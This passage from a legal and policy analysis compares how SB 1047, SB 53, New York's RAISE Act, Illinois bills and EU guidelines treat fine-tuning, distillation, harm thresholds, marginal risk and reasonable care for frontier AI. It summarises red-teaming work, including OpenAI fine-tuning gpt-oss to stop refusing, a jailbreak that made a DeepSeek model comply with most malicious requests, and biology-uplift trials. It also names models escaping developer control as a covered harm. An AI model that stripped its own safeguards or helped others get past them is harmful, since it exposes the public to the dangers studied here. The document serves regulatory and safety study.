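Leaving the original developer responsible, as the bill does, makes sense if a modifier only removes safeguards, because the dangerous ability was already in the model and the original developer was the one who could have tested for it. But the rule fits badly if the modifier trains the model on specialized data that the original developer deliberately left out. The modifier then supplies the dangerous knowledge and knows exactly what is in the data, but has no duties under the bill if its training run costs $1 million. An injured person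 could still sue the modifier for ordinary negligence.

The threshold is a reasonable measure of a modifier's resources and its contribution to the finished model. A company that can spend $42 million on fine-tuning can afford a safety protocol and an auditor, and a run of that size is a substantial part of the model's training. These are good reasons to give the modifier its own duties, but weaker reasons to release the original developer from responsibility, since a $60 million run can leave the original model's most dangerous abilities intact.

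### New York's distillation clause

SB 1047 had no rule for distillation. It defined fine-tuning as adjusting the weights of a covered model or derivative, and a student model trained from scratch on a covered model's outputs has its own weights. The bill therefore did not cover the student model unless its own training passed the thresholds for a new covered model.

New York's legislature tried to close this gap with the RAISE Act. The version it passed in June 2025 counted any model distilled from another frontier model as a frontier model if the distilled model's own computing cost more than $5 million, as Hunton explains. At $2 per chip-hour, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, less than 4 percent of the general threshold. An earlier print of the bill from the New York State Senate had no separate cost floor for distilled models. It defined distillation as a supervised learning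 technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities".

Even with this clause, a company could distill a frontier model without taking on any duties, because the act placed its duties only on large developers, which had to meet its $100 million test of total spending. Suppose a lab spends $150 million on a frontier model and $8 million on distilling it. Both models are frontier models, and the lab has duties for both. If a rival buys access to the lab's model and spends $8 million distilling it, the rival's model is a frontier model too. But the rival has spent only $8 million, so it is not a large developer and has no duties for the model.

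Distillation by outsiders weakens a compute threshold more than anything else does, and the clause did little about it. It would also have missed DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models, because their teacher, R1, was trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations. For the models it did cover, regulators would have had to decide what "similar" meant, the same difficulty that helped defeat California's performance clause. They would also have had to find out whose outputs a developer had trained on. AI-written text is now common on the internet, so a developer might use some of a rival's outputs without knowing it.

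The earlier Senate print had a clearer rule for one kind of transfer. If a developer sold all of its intellectual property rights in a frontier model, the buyer became the large developer and took over its duties. A developer that publishes weights under a license normally keeps some rights, so it could not have passed on its duties this way.

The amendment that Hochul signed in March 2026 removed the distillation clause and the $100 million cost test, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes the final definition as conforming to California's. A distilled model is now covered only if it qualifies through its own training.

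### How the enacted laws count later training

California's SB 53 counts a developer's later training towards its threshold of 10^26 operations, so it has no separate threshold for fine-tuning. New York copied this wording almost exactly. If a developer pretrains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then spends 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, and the model is covered.

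The result changes if an unrelated person does the second part of the training. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing to meet the threshold. The most natural reading is that each person counts only its own operations. The original developer has used 9 × 10^25 operations and the second developer 2 × 10^25, so neither is a frontier developer, even though the finished model took more than 10^26 operations to train.

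On the same reading, none of the three modifiers in the earlier example would have duties in New York. To have them, a modifier would need to spend about $139 million at $2 per chip-hour. Cooley still advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether the law applies to them, which is sensible because no court has interpreted the definition.

Under New York's law, the original developer has a continuing duty to report critical safety incidents that involve its frontier models, and the law does not expressly exclude versions that other people have modified. Hochul seems to have expected reports on such versions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces a memo in which she wrote that a report on a model modified by an unaffiliated third party could describe the limits of the developer's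 knowledge. The reporting section of S. 8828 does not repeat that assurance. An open-weight developer may learn of an incident from the news, long after the person who modified the model can be traced.

### The European one-third rule

Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models, someone who modifies such a model becomes the provider of a new one, and takes on a provider's legal duties, if the modification uses more than one third of the compute that trained the original. The Commission expected few modifications to reach that level at first.

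Unlike a fixed limit, a proportional limit rises with the compute used to train the original model. The table shows how each rule affects the $60 million company, which uses 4.3 × 10^25 operations, when the original model is the nonprofit's and when it is a larger one trained with 10^27 operations.

| Rule | Limit for the nonprofit's model | Is the company responsible? | Limit for the larger model | Is the company responsible? |
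|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 25 percent version | 3 × 10^25 | Yes | 2.5 × 10^26 | No |
| SB 1047, final text | 3 × 10^25 and $10 million | Yes | 3 × 10^25 and $10 million | Yes |
| European one-third rule | 4 × 10^25 | Yes | 3.3 × 10^26 | No |
| New York, as amended | 10^26 | No | 10^26 | No |

The company contributes only about 4 percent of the larger model's total training. SB 1047's final text would still have made the company the developer and stopped treating its version as a derivative of the original. The European rule does not give the company a provider's duties, which better reflects who created most of the model's abilities. Neither rule depends on what the company's training data contained.

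A proportional rule also depends on the original model's training compute, which most leading developers keep secret. California's 25 percent version would have required developers to share that figure with modifiers. The Commission instead set a fallback limit for modifiers who cannot know or estimate it. If the AI Act classes the original model as a systemic risk, the limit is one third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. That much compute costs about $4.6 million at $2 per chip-hour, so the $20 million company would become a provider if it could neither learn nor estimate the original compute.

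## Which harms count and how marginal risk enters the test

Compute and revenue thresholds determine which developers have duties, and the harm definition determines which disasters those duties cover. SB 1047 and SB 3444 use the term "critical harm", while the enacted laws in California, New York and Illinois use "catastrophic risk". Each definition sets a minimum size for the harm and lists the ways a model can be involved in it. Most also exclude harm from information that people could have found without the model. This exclusion is the closest thing in the bills to a measure of marginal risk.

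### How large the harm must be

| Bill or draft | People killed or seriously injured | Property damage |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text | "mass casualties" | $500 million or more |
| SB 3444 | 100 or more | $1 billion or more |
| SB 53, July 2025 version | more than 100 | more than $1 billion |
| RAISE Act, before the 2026 amendment | 100 or more | $1 billion or more |
| SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as enacted | more than 50 | more than $1 billion |
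| Anthropic's federal draft, October 2026 | more than 50 | more than $1 billion |

SB 1047 did not define mass casualties, as AGORA's copy of the final text shows. SB 53 first set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to the July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, and the legislature later lowered it to more than 50. The earlier text of New York's RAISE Act used 100 deaths, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, but an amendment replaced that definition with California's, as Cooley explains. Illinois then adopted a definition in SB 315 that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls "virtually identical" to California's and New York's.

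In dollar terms, halving the number of people lowered the casualty threshold below the damage threshold. Federal agencies value preventing a death at roughly $13 million, so preventing 100 deaths is worth about $1.3 billion and preventing 51 is worth about $660 million.

A minimum harm size excludes some releases with high expected harm. A 10 percent chance of $400 million in damage is an expected loss of $40 million, while a 0.1 percent chance of a $10 billion disaster is an expected loss of $10 million. Only the second harm is large enough to count. The best defense of the minimum is that ordinary lawsuits already deter the smaller harm, because many developers could pay $400 million and very few could pay $10 billion.

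The enacted laws also require the harm to arise from a single incident. If criminals used a model for a thousand ransomware attacks on hospitals that cost $2 million each, the damage would total $2 billion, but a court might treat the attacks as a thousand separate incidents. SB 1047 expressly included a series of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. SB 53 does not count a fall in share prices as property damage, an exemption that legislators added in September 2025, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

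In SB 3444, the minimum has the opposite effect, because the bill gives immunity only for critical harms. This discourages some precautions that make disasters smaller. If a careless developer has met the bill's publication conditions and its model causes $3 billion of damage through an autonomous crime, the developer owes nothing. If a better safeguard had limited the damage to $900 million, the harm would have been too small for immunity, and the developer could have owed the full amount.

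### Anthropic's leaked federal draft

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used California's figures for another purpose in a draft federal AI safety bill. The company had been circulating the confidential draft in Congress, and Politico published it on October 16, 2026. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a model. The department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk that a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

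SB 53 uses these figures to determine which dangers a company must write about, while the draft uses them to limit the government's power to stop a model. Even if the department could prove that a model was about to help someone injure 40 people, the harm would be too small to meet the draft's test. A judge also might not consider a risk imminent if the department proved a 5 percent chance of a pandemic within three years. The imminence requirement is especially unsuitable for open-weight models because a court order is most useful before the developer publishes the weights, when imminent harm is hardest to show.

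Critics focused on the court procedure. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or outside evaluators. It would also have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, by then general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft did not direct the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

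Hashim judged Anthropic's draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the House bill with licensed outside reviewers. Evaluators under the draft could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected them to compete by offering the least demanding audits at the lowest price. The draft would also override the three state laws and prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. However, Hashim preferred its provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research to those in the FRONTIER Act.

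Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the harm figures came directly from California law and did not relieve companies of liability. He said it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds" but did not commit to lowering them. The company did commit to rewriting the section that overrides state laws. Cimino also argued that a power to halt models needs protection against abuse, but that the standard must not be so high that the government can never use it.

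The reply did not satisfy Mowshowitz (2026), who writes the blog Don't Worry About the Vase. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz describes the figures as an old compromise between industry and people worried about AI. Mowshowitz thinks complaints that the figures are too high were always valid and that recent incidents have made those complaints easier to argue. Because some AI disasters would be permanent, Mowshowitz wants the government to be able to take a model down first and argue about it in court afterwards.

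### From "significantly more difficult" to "materially enabled"

The March 2024 version of SB 1047 included marginal risk in its definition of a hazardous capability. A model had such a capability if people could use it to cause a listed harm that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). Legislators removed this comparison by the final version, which defined a critical harm as one "caused or materially enabled" by a covered model or a derivative. A separate clause excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere.

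SB 1047 did not define "materially enabled", and the choice of meaning matters. Suppose an attacker would succeed 2 percent of the time with a search engine and 3 percent of the time with a model. If an attack with the model succeeds, the probability that the model made the difference is:

(3 − 2) / 3 ≈ 33 percent

Civil plaintiffs in America generally have to prove that the defendant more likely than not caused their harm. A victim who had to prove that the attack would have failed without the model would therefore lose. But if a successful attack does $10 billion of damage, the model adds $100 million of expected harm to every attempt by raising the chance of success by one percentage point.

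In general, if a model multiplies the attacker's chance of success by R, the probability that it made the difference is (R − 1) / R, which exceeds one half only when R is greater than 2. A court that read "materially enabled" as "substantially contributed to" could hold a developer responsible at lower values of R. The March wording was open to the same dispute, because a judge would have had to decide how much added difficulty counted as "significantly" more difficult.

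The test in the enacted laws is whether the model would "materially contribute" to the harm. New York's earlier text required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, a standard that the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes as narrower. Read literally, the earlier text would have exempted release B in the earlier example, because a 6 percent chance of a $10 billion disaster is not probable.

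### What counts as information available elsewhere

The public-information exclusion depends on which sources count. Under SB 1047, the information had to be available from a source other than a covered model or its derivatives. Under SB 53, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it must be available from a source "other than a foundation model". A foundation model is any general-purpose model trained on broad data, whatever its size. The Illinois General Assembly's text of SB 315 has the same wording, and Davis Polk describes a similar exclusion in New York.

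| Where else people can get the information | SB 1047 | SB 53 and SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| A textbook or website | harm excluded | harm excluded |
| An open-weight model below the compute threshold | harm excluded | harm counts |
| Another company's covered frontier model | harm counts | harm counts |

SB 1047 would have become weaker as small open models improved. If Kimi K3 could give the same answer as a covered model, the covered model's developer could have argued that the answer was already public. The enacted laws rule out that argument by comparing a frontier model with a world that has no general-purpose AI.

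SB 53 excludes information only if it is public "in a substantially similar form". If a model combines forty technical papers into one working procedure, the exclusion does not apply, because the facts were public but the procedure was not. SB 1047 might have reached the same result because an ordinary person could not reasonably have assembled the procedure. The two tests differ when a single obscure technical journal contains the complete procedure. SB 53 excludes it because it is public in the same form, but SB 1047 might not have, since an ordinary person might never find or understand it.

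SB 53 had no such exclusion in July 2025. Legislators added one in September to answer opponents. The Illinois General Assembly's text of SB 3444 still has none. Because that bill grants immunity for critical harms, leaving out the exclusion protects developers.

### A biological attack

Suppose somebody with no laboratory training uses a frontier model for four months, produces a pathogen and kills 200 people with it. The model summarizes published facts about the disease. It also uses photographs of failed experiments to explain what went wrong.

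All of the bills would treat 200 deaths from a biological weapon as a large enough harm, assuming a court accepted them as mass casualties under SB 1047. The summary of published facts would not count under SB 1047 or the enacted laws. The advice about the failed experiments would probably count, because no website diagnoses this person's mistakes. Under the enacted laws, a plaintiff or regulator would also have to show that the advice was "expert-level assistance", which experienced laboratory workers could testify about.

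The remaining question is how much the advice contributed. If the attacker's notes show months of failure followed by success soon after the model's diagnosis, that is strong evidence that the advice helped. The evidence is much weaker if the attacker also had help from a trained friend. If a small open model could have given the same diagnosis, SB 1047 would have excluded the harm, while SB 53 still includes it.

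If the advice did count, a careless developer could have faced a state lawsuit under SB 1047. The enacted laws would require the developer to report the attack, and SB 3444 might give it immunity.

### A cyberattack on a power grid

Suppose criminals use a frontier model to damage a regional power grid and nobody is injured. In one version, a person directs the attack and the model supplies precise instructions. In the other, the model acts as an agent and carries out the attack without supervision.

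| | $700 million, person in charge | $700 million, autonomous | $1.2 billion, person in charge | $1.2 billion, autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | critical harm | critical harm | critical harm | critical harm |
| SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 | not covered | not covered | not covered | covered |
| SB 3444 | no immunity | no immunity | no immunity | immunity available |

SB 1047 covered a model that gave precise instructions for an attack. The enacted laws cover a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so they leave out an expert criminal who uses the model to work much faster. That is a serious gap, because speeding up an attack is an obvious way to misuse a capable coding model. The enacted laws are broader in one respect. SB 1047 listed only cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, while SB 53 covers a cyberattack on any target.

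In the last row, SB 3444 could protect a developer whose agent attacked the grid by itself, but an ordinary negligence suit could proceed if a person had directed the attack. The reverse would make more sense, because the developer has more control over its agent than over a criminal's decisions.

The exclusion for public information also works poorly for agents. If an agent breaks into a network using a method that anyone can find online, the harm still comes from what the agent did with it. An agent that tries such a method on ten thousand networks in one night may add a great deal of risk without producing any new information.

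### A framework for marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a way to assess this extra risk. They compared open models with closed models and with older technology such as web search. Their framework has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model and how.
2. Estimate the risk that already exists without open models.
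3. Identify the defenses that already exist against it.
4. Look for evidence that open models increase the risk beyond that level.
5. Consider how easily society can defend itself against the increase.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties behind the conclusion.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to the automated discovery of software flaws. They judged the marginal risk of open models low, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the models too. But they found that open image generators did increase the risk of people making sexual images of real people without their consent. They also reviewed earlier studies of seven types of misuse and found that most had completed only some of the steps.

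Their judgment about software flaws applied to the models of early 2024. Open models have since come within months of the best closed models in cyber abilities, so an analyst would have to repeat at least the last three steps.

The bills' lists of harms cover step 1 of the framework, and the public-information exclusion covers part of step 2. None of the harm definitions covers step 5, how easily people could defend against a new risk. If power companies could block a new form of attack with a cheap software update, the marginal risk would be much lower than if they had to replace equipment, but both cases would count equally under the definitions.

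The US Commerce Department adopted a similar approach in July 2024, when its National Telecommunications and Information Administration completed a study of open-weight models required by President Biden's executive order. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* concluded that the evidence was insufficient either to justify restrictions or to rule out future ones. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with agreed thresholds and prepare to act. The conclusion is now mainly of historical interest, because it came out only a week after Llama 3.1 405B.

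### Experiments with novices

Researchers measure biological uplift, the improvement AI gives a person, by comparing people who have a model with people who have only the internet. Three experiments from 2025 and 2026 reached quite different results.

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic ran a trial in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Experts graded the plans. Participants with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and those with a version of Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63 percent. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for stronger protections, so it released the model with those protections.

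In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, some with up to 13 hours to work. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. On three of the four sets for which the researchers had expert scores, the novices with AI outscored experts who had only the internet. About 90 percent of participants said the models' safeguards gave them little trouble.

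The effect was much smaller for physical work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to an AI group or an internet group and had them work in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. The tasks together imitated the steps for producing a virus from its genetic code. Only 5.2 percent of the AI group and 6.6 percent of the internet group finished the core sequence.

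| Experiment | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, written plan | 25% | 63% | 2.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues, computer tasks | not a single score | not a single score | 4.2 |
| Hong and colleagues, growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.2 |
| Hong and colleagues, core sequence | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Hong and colleagues' percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

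In the causation formula, a ratio of 1.4 gives a 29 percent probability that the model made the difference, and a ratio of 2.62 gives 62 percent. The experiment therefore can't settle whether a victim could prove causation, even for the models it used. The ratio of 4.2 from the computer tasks would give 76 percent, but answering correctly on a computer does not itself cause deaths. Those results are better evidence that a model gives expert-level assistance than that a novice would succeed with it.

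All three experiments used models that are now more than a year old. The laboratory participants also worked on harmless materials for a few weeks, while a determined attacker could keep trying for years.

### Tests of open-weight models

OpenAI instead acted as the attacker before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned the larger model to make it as dangerous as they could. They trained it to stop refusing requests, then used reinforcement learning to improve it at biological tasks with web browsing and at hacking exercises.

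The modified model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. It did somewhat better in biology than existing open models such as DeepSeek's R1, but on most of the biology tests at least one of those models came close to it without any special training. OpenAI treated these results as evidence that publishing the weights would not add much risk.

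The comparison with o3 is less reassuring than the comparison with open models. A criminal who used o3 had to get past its safeguards and OpenAI's monitoring, and could not retrain it freely, so the realistic alternative was another open model.

No state law would have required these tests. OpenAI reported that training the larger model took 2.1 million H100 chip-hours. At the chip speed in the earlier examples, that is about 3 × 10^24 operations, or 3 percent of the compute threshold. SB 53 therefore would not have required OpenAI to assess the model even if the law had been in force.

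In September 2025, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared three DeepSeek models with four American models on 19 benchmarks. The American models were more capable, especially at software and cyber tasks. But when testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models. Comparing capabilities alone can therefore understate an open model's marginal risk, because a more capable closed model is of little use to an attacker if it refuses to help.

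### The baseline problem

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with models that people could already download. If every developer does the same, a series of small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

Suppose a determined attacker has a 1 percent chance of causing a $10 billion disaster with the internet alone, and each new model raises that chance by 15 percent over the previous model. A regulator that ignores increases below 20 percent will never object to a release. After ten releases, the attacker's chance is about 4 percent, and the expected harm from each attempt has risen from $100 million to $405 million.

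Two developers can also each use the other's release as an excuse. If both publish equally dangerous models in the same week, each can correctly say that withholding its own would have changed nothing. Tort law has dealt with a similar problem when two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Courts have generally held that anyone who set one of the fires is responsible.

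Developers can avoid the problem by also using a fixed limit, as OpenAI did when it required the model to stay below its "High" level as well as add little to what was available. But a developer can change its own limit. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so the standard could again depend on what rivals release.

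SB 3444 partly prevents small increases in risk from adding up unnoticed. A developer need not publish a new protocol and report if it does not reasonably foresee a material difference between its new model and one that it "previously evaluated", so an unevaluated model can't serve as the comparison. In the example, the first model after an evaluation is 15 percent more dangerous and might not need a new assessment, but the next is 32 percent more dangerous than the last evaluated model and would need one. However, the developer only has to publish the assessment. It can keep its immunity no matter how much the total risk rises, unless releasing the model becomes reckless.

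The enacted laws avoid the problem more completely because their public-information exclusion ignores what other foundation models can do, so all ten increases count. But the laws can also count risk that a release does not add. If the tenth model is only as dangerous as nine others that anyone can download, withholding it prevents no harm. If it had release A's benefits, society would lose $400 million. This flaw matters less for a disclosure law, which doesn't stop the release, than it would for a law that imposed liability.

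Defenders of the marginal approach also argue that small steps give society time to adapt. Software companies can fix the flaws that people find with one model before the next arrives, and hospitals can prepare for new threats. This is a good argument about software, which engineers can repair quickly, but a weaker one about biology, where developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer than the few months between model releases.

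Another possible solution is to make each developer pay for the expected harm it adds, however small. In the example, the first release adds $15 million per attempt and the tenth adds about $53 million, so payments for all ten releases would total the full $305 million. The gap appears only because the regulator ignores small increases. An ordinary causation rule would also ignore them, since a 15 percent increase means only a 13 percent probability that the latest model made the difference.

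Courts have occasionally divided liability by probability instead. In 1980, California's Supreme Court allowed people injured by the drug DES to recover from its manufacturers in proportion to their market shares, because the victims could not prove which company had made the pills. A similar rule could make each AI developer liable for its share of the added risk, though a court would need much better estimates of uplift than current experiments provide. None of the bills includes such a rule.

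## Reasonable care as the standard of conduct

SB 1047 required the developer of a covered model to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms. This is the ordinary standard of negligence law, under which a court decides after a disaster whether the developer did enough. Supporters of strict liability think the standard is too weak, because a developer that took reasonable care pays nothing if its model still causes a disaster.

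### What a covered developer had to do

The bill broke the general standard into specific tasks. According to the final text in AGORA, the safety protocol had to be objective and detailed enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm. It also had to keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, for as long as the model stayed available plus five years. That period might never have ended for an open-weight model, because people could keep sharing it.

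Within 30 days of release, and every year afterwards, the chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign a statement of compliance. The statement had to assess the risk that a critical harm could happen even if the company followed its protocol. An officer who called this risk negligible would have had trouble defending that assessment after a disaster. Earlier versions of the bill required such certifications to be made under penalty of perjury, but legislators removed that penalty in August 2024.

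### From "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

The same August amendments, which followed lobbying by Anthropic and others, replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout the bill. Developers had previously been required to provide reasonable assurance that their models would not pose an unreasonable risk. Calvin explained that models can behave unexpectedly and that developers can't foresee every harm. Reasonable care was also the more familiar term in tort law.

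Reasonable care is a standard for the developer's conduct, whereas an assurance is about the result. Suppose a developer runs every test that experts recommend but still can't tell whether some new fine-tuning method would bring out a dangerous ability. It has probably taken reasonable care, but it would struggle to give an assurance.

The change was smaller than it looks, because the final text kept a separate ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The ban did not mention care, so the Attorney General could have argued that a release was illegal even if a careful developer had misjudged the risk. A court would probably have judged the risk by what the developer knew or should have found out, which is close to negligence, but the text left this unclear.

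### The four factors

The amendments also told courts what to consider when deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care:

1. The quality of its safety and security protocol.
2. How faithfully it implemented and followed the protocol.
3. How its protocol, both as written and as carried out, compared with those of companies whose models were about as powerful.
4. How thoroughly it investigated, recorded, assessed and managed the risk that its model would lead to a critical harm.

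The factors partly correct for each other. A developer could do well on the second by promising little and keeping its promises, but it would then do badly on the first and third. The fourth applies to a developer that follows a good protocol mechanically and ignores a warning sign the protocol does not cover.

The bill called all four factors "relevant but not conclusive", so the quality of a developer's safety protocol would not have decided a case by itself. The factors would have guided judges and juries, whereas Illinois's SB 3444 offers developers immunity. The bill also required California's Government Operations Agency to publish yearly guidance on preventing unreasonable risks. Developers would have had to consider that guidance, along with industry best practices and federal standards, but following it would not have guaranteed that a court would find that they had taken reasonable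 care.

### The Hand formula and a delayed release

Learned Hand's test for negligence came from a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbor while nobody was aboard. As a formula, with B for the burden of a precaution, P for the probability of the accident and L for the loss, a precaution is due when:

B < P × L

Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so the useful comparison is between the cost of each further precaution and the expected harm it prevents.

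Suppose a developer is about to publish the weights of a model like release A, with a 1 percent chance of causing a $10 billion disaster. The developer could delay the release while outside experts fine-tune the model, look for dangerous abilities and help remove them. Each month of delay costs $15 million. The developer bears $3 million of this in testing costs and lost earnings, and users lose $12 million because they get the model later. The experts find the most serious problems in the first month of testing and fewer in later months.

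| Month of testing | Chance of disaster afterwards | Expected harm prevented, open release | Expected harm prevented, closed release |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6% | $40 million | $20 million |
| Second | 0.4% | $20 million | $10 million |
| Third | 0.3% | $10 million | $5 million |

For the open release, each of the first two months of delay prevents more than $15 million of expected harm, but the third costs more than the harm it prevents, so reasonable care requires a two-month delay. The last column is based on the assumption that a developer that kept the weights could avoid half of the harm without delaying release, by watching for misuse and withdrawing the model. That developer would need to wait only one month.

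The answer depends on whose costs the court counts. If it counted only the developer's $3 million a month, all three months would be worthwhile. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), defends negligence partly because it takes better account of benefits that go to other people. This matters most to open-weight developers, whose users receive most of the benefit. Counting those benefits also means the formula can excuse a developer from a test it could easily afford, because the delay would deprive its users of too much.

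The required delay depends even more on the probability of disaster. If the initial risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the first month of delay would prevent only $4 million of expected harm, and reasonable care would not require any of these delays. No developer can reliably tell those two risks apart, and a jury that has just seen the disaster may find the higher figure easier to believe.

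### Care when nobody can recall the weights

The developer of an open-weight model must take nearly all its precautions before publication. Afterwards it can warn people and help defenders, but it can't fix the copies that others hold. A careful developer might offer the model through its own servers first, watch what users do with it, and publish the weights later. It might also attack its own model as a criminal would, as OpenAI did before it released gpt-oss. SB 1047 took a similar approach by requiring developers' safety protocols to describe how their tests accounted for later modifications to the model.

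The duty to install "appropriate safeguards" is harder to apply. The usual safeguard is training a model to refuse dangerous requests, but other people can remove this training with cheap fine-tuning. If a court considered refusal training useless in an open model, the developer's main remaining precautions would be to leave dangerous material out of the training data or keep the weights private. Leaving the material out reduces some useful abilities, especially in biology, and a determined modifier may be able to put it back. In the hardest cases, reasonable care would therefore depend on whether the developer should have published the weights at all.

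### Comparison with other developers

The third factor compares a developer with its peers, which could let an industry set its own low standard. If all five leading companies skipped an expensive test, each could show that its protocol was comparable to the others'. A company that added the test would raise the standard for everyone, so its rivals would have a reason to discourage it from doing so.

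In 1932, Judge Learned Hand decided a negligence case about two tugboats that lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather reports. Few tug owners supplied radios, but Hand held the owners responsible because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) makes the same point about AI. American courts look for reasonable practice, which may be stricter than common practice, so a voluntary standard such as the federal government's AI Risk Management Framework can carry legal weight even if few companies follow it.

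SB 1047 was consistent with that rule, since no single factor was conclusive, but a jury would have had little besides industry practice to consider. A tug owner in 1932 could easily buy a radio, and its use was well understood, whereas no such proven device exists for preventing a model from helping with a biological attack. Lawyers would probably have spent much of a trial comparing the defendant with its rivals.

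The comparison is also unclear for open-weight developers. If "developers of comparably powerful models" includes closed-weight developers, an open-weight developer compares poorly because it has no monitoring after release. If a court compares it only with other open-weight developers, the standard could be very low. The bill's text supports the broader comparison because it mentions only the power of the models, not how developers distribute them.

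### Penalties and damages

After the August amendments, the state could collect the civil penalty of up to 10 percent of training compute cost (30 percent for a later violation) only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that skipped its yearly audit without endangering anyone might have faced a court order to hire an auditor, but not this penalty.

For a model trained with $100 million of compute, the maximum penalty for a first violation is $10 million. That is 2 percent of $500 million, the smallest amount of property damage that counted as a critical harm. The maximum would reach $500 million only if the training compute cost $5 billion.

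Suppose a $5 million precaution would remove a 5 percent chance of a $500 million harm. Under the Hand formula, reasonable care requires the precaution because it costs less than the $25 million of expected harm it prevents. But if the penalty is $10 million, the expected penalty for skipping the precaution is only $500,000, so a developer concerned only with the penalty would expect to save $4.5 million by skipping it.

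The bill therefore depended on damages for most of its deterrent effect. If the developer also had to pay for the full harm, its expected liability would rise to $25.5 million, and it would buy the precaution. The Attorney General could seek damages, although the bill did not specify whose losses they would cover, and victims could still bring their own suits. If victims could prove the model's contribution in only one case in twenty, expected damages would fall to $1.25 million, and the developer would again save money by skipping the precaution.

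The state could also seek punitive damages, which a defendant pays as punishment, on top of compensation for the harm it caused. California allows them only for malice, oppression or fraud, so a merely careless release would not qualify.

The penalty mattered more for imminent threats, when there might be no damage to compensate. If a developer published dangerous weights and nobody had used them yet, the state could have fined it $10 million. An injunction might have stopped the developer from distributing the weights further, but it could not have retrieved copies already downloaded.

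### What the bill added to negligence law

AI developers already owe a duty of reasonable care to anyone they foreseeably put at risk. An article on the legal site Lawfare concludes that developers already face considerable liability if they are negligent in developing, storing or releasing a system that causes physical harm or property damage. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 report by Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, likewise treats existing tort law as a source of liability when models "inflict, or are used to inflict" large-scale harm, and explains how developers might reduce their exposure.

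SB 1047 used an existing standard of care, and its main additions concerned evidence and timing. An ordinary plaintiff has to wait for an injury and then find out what the developer knew. Under the bill, the developer would already have published a safety protocol, kept its test results and hired an auditor, and the state could have gone to court before anyone was hurt. The bill would also have explicitly required developers to guard against other people's misuse of their models. In an ordinary suit, a developer could argue that a terrorist's crime relieved it of responsibility, and courts in different states might rule differently on that argument.

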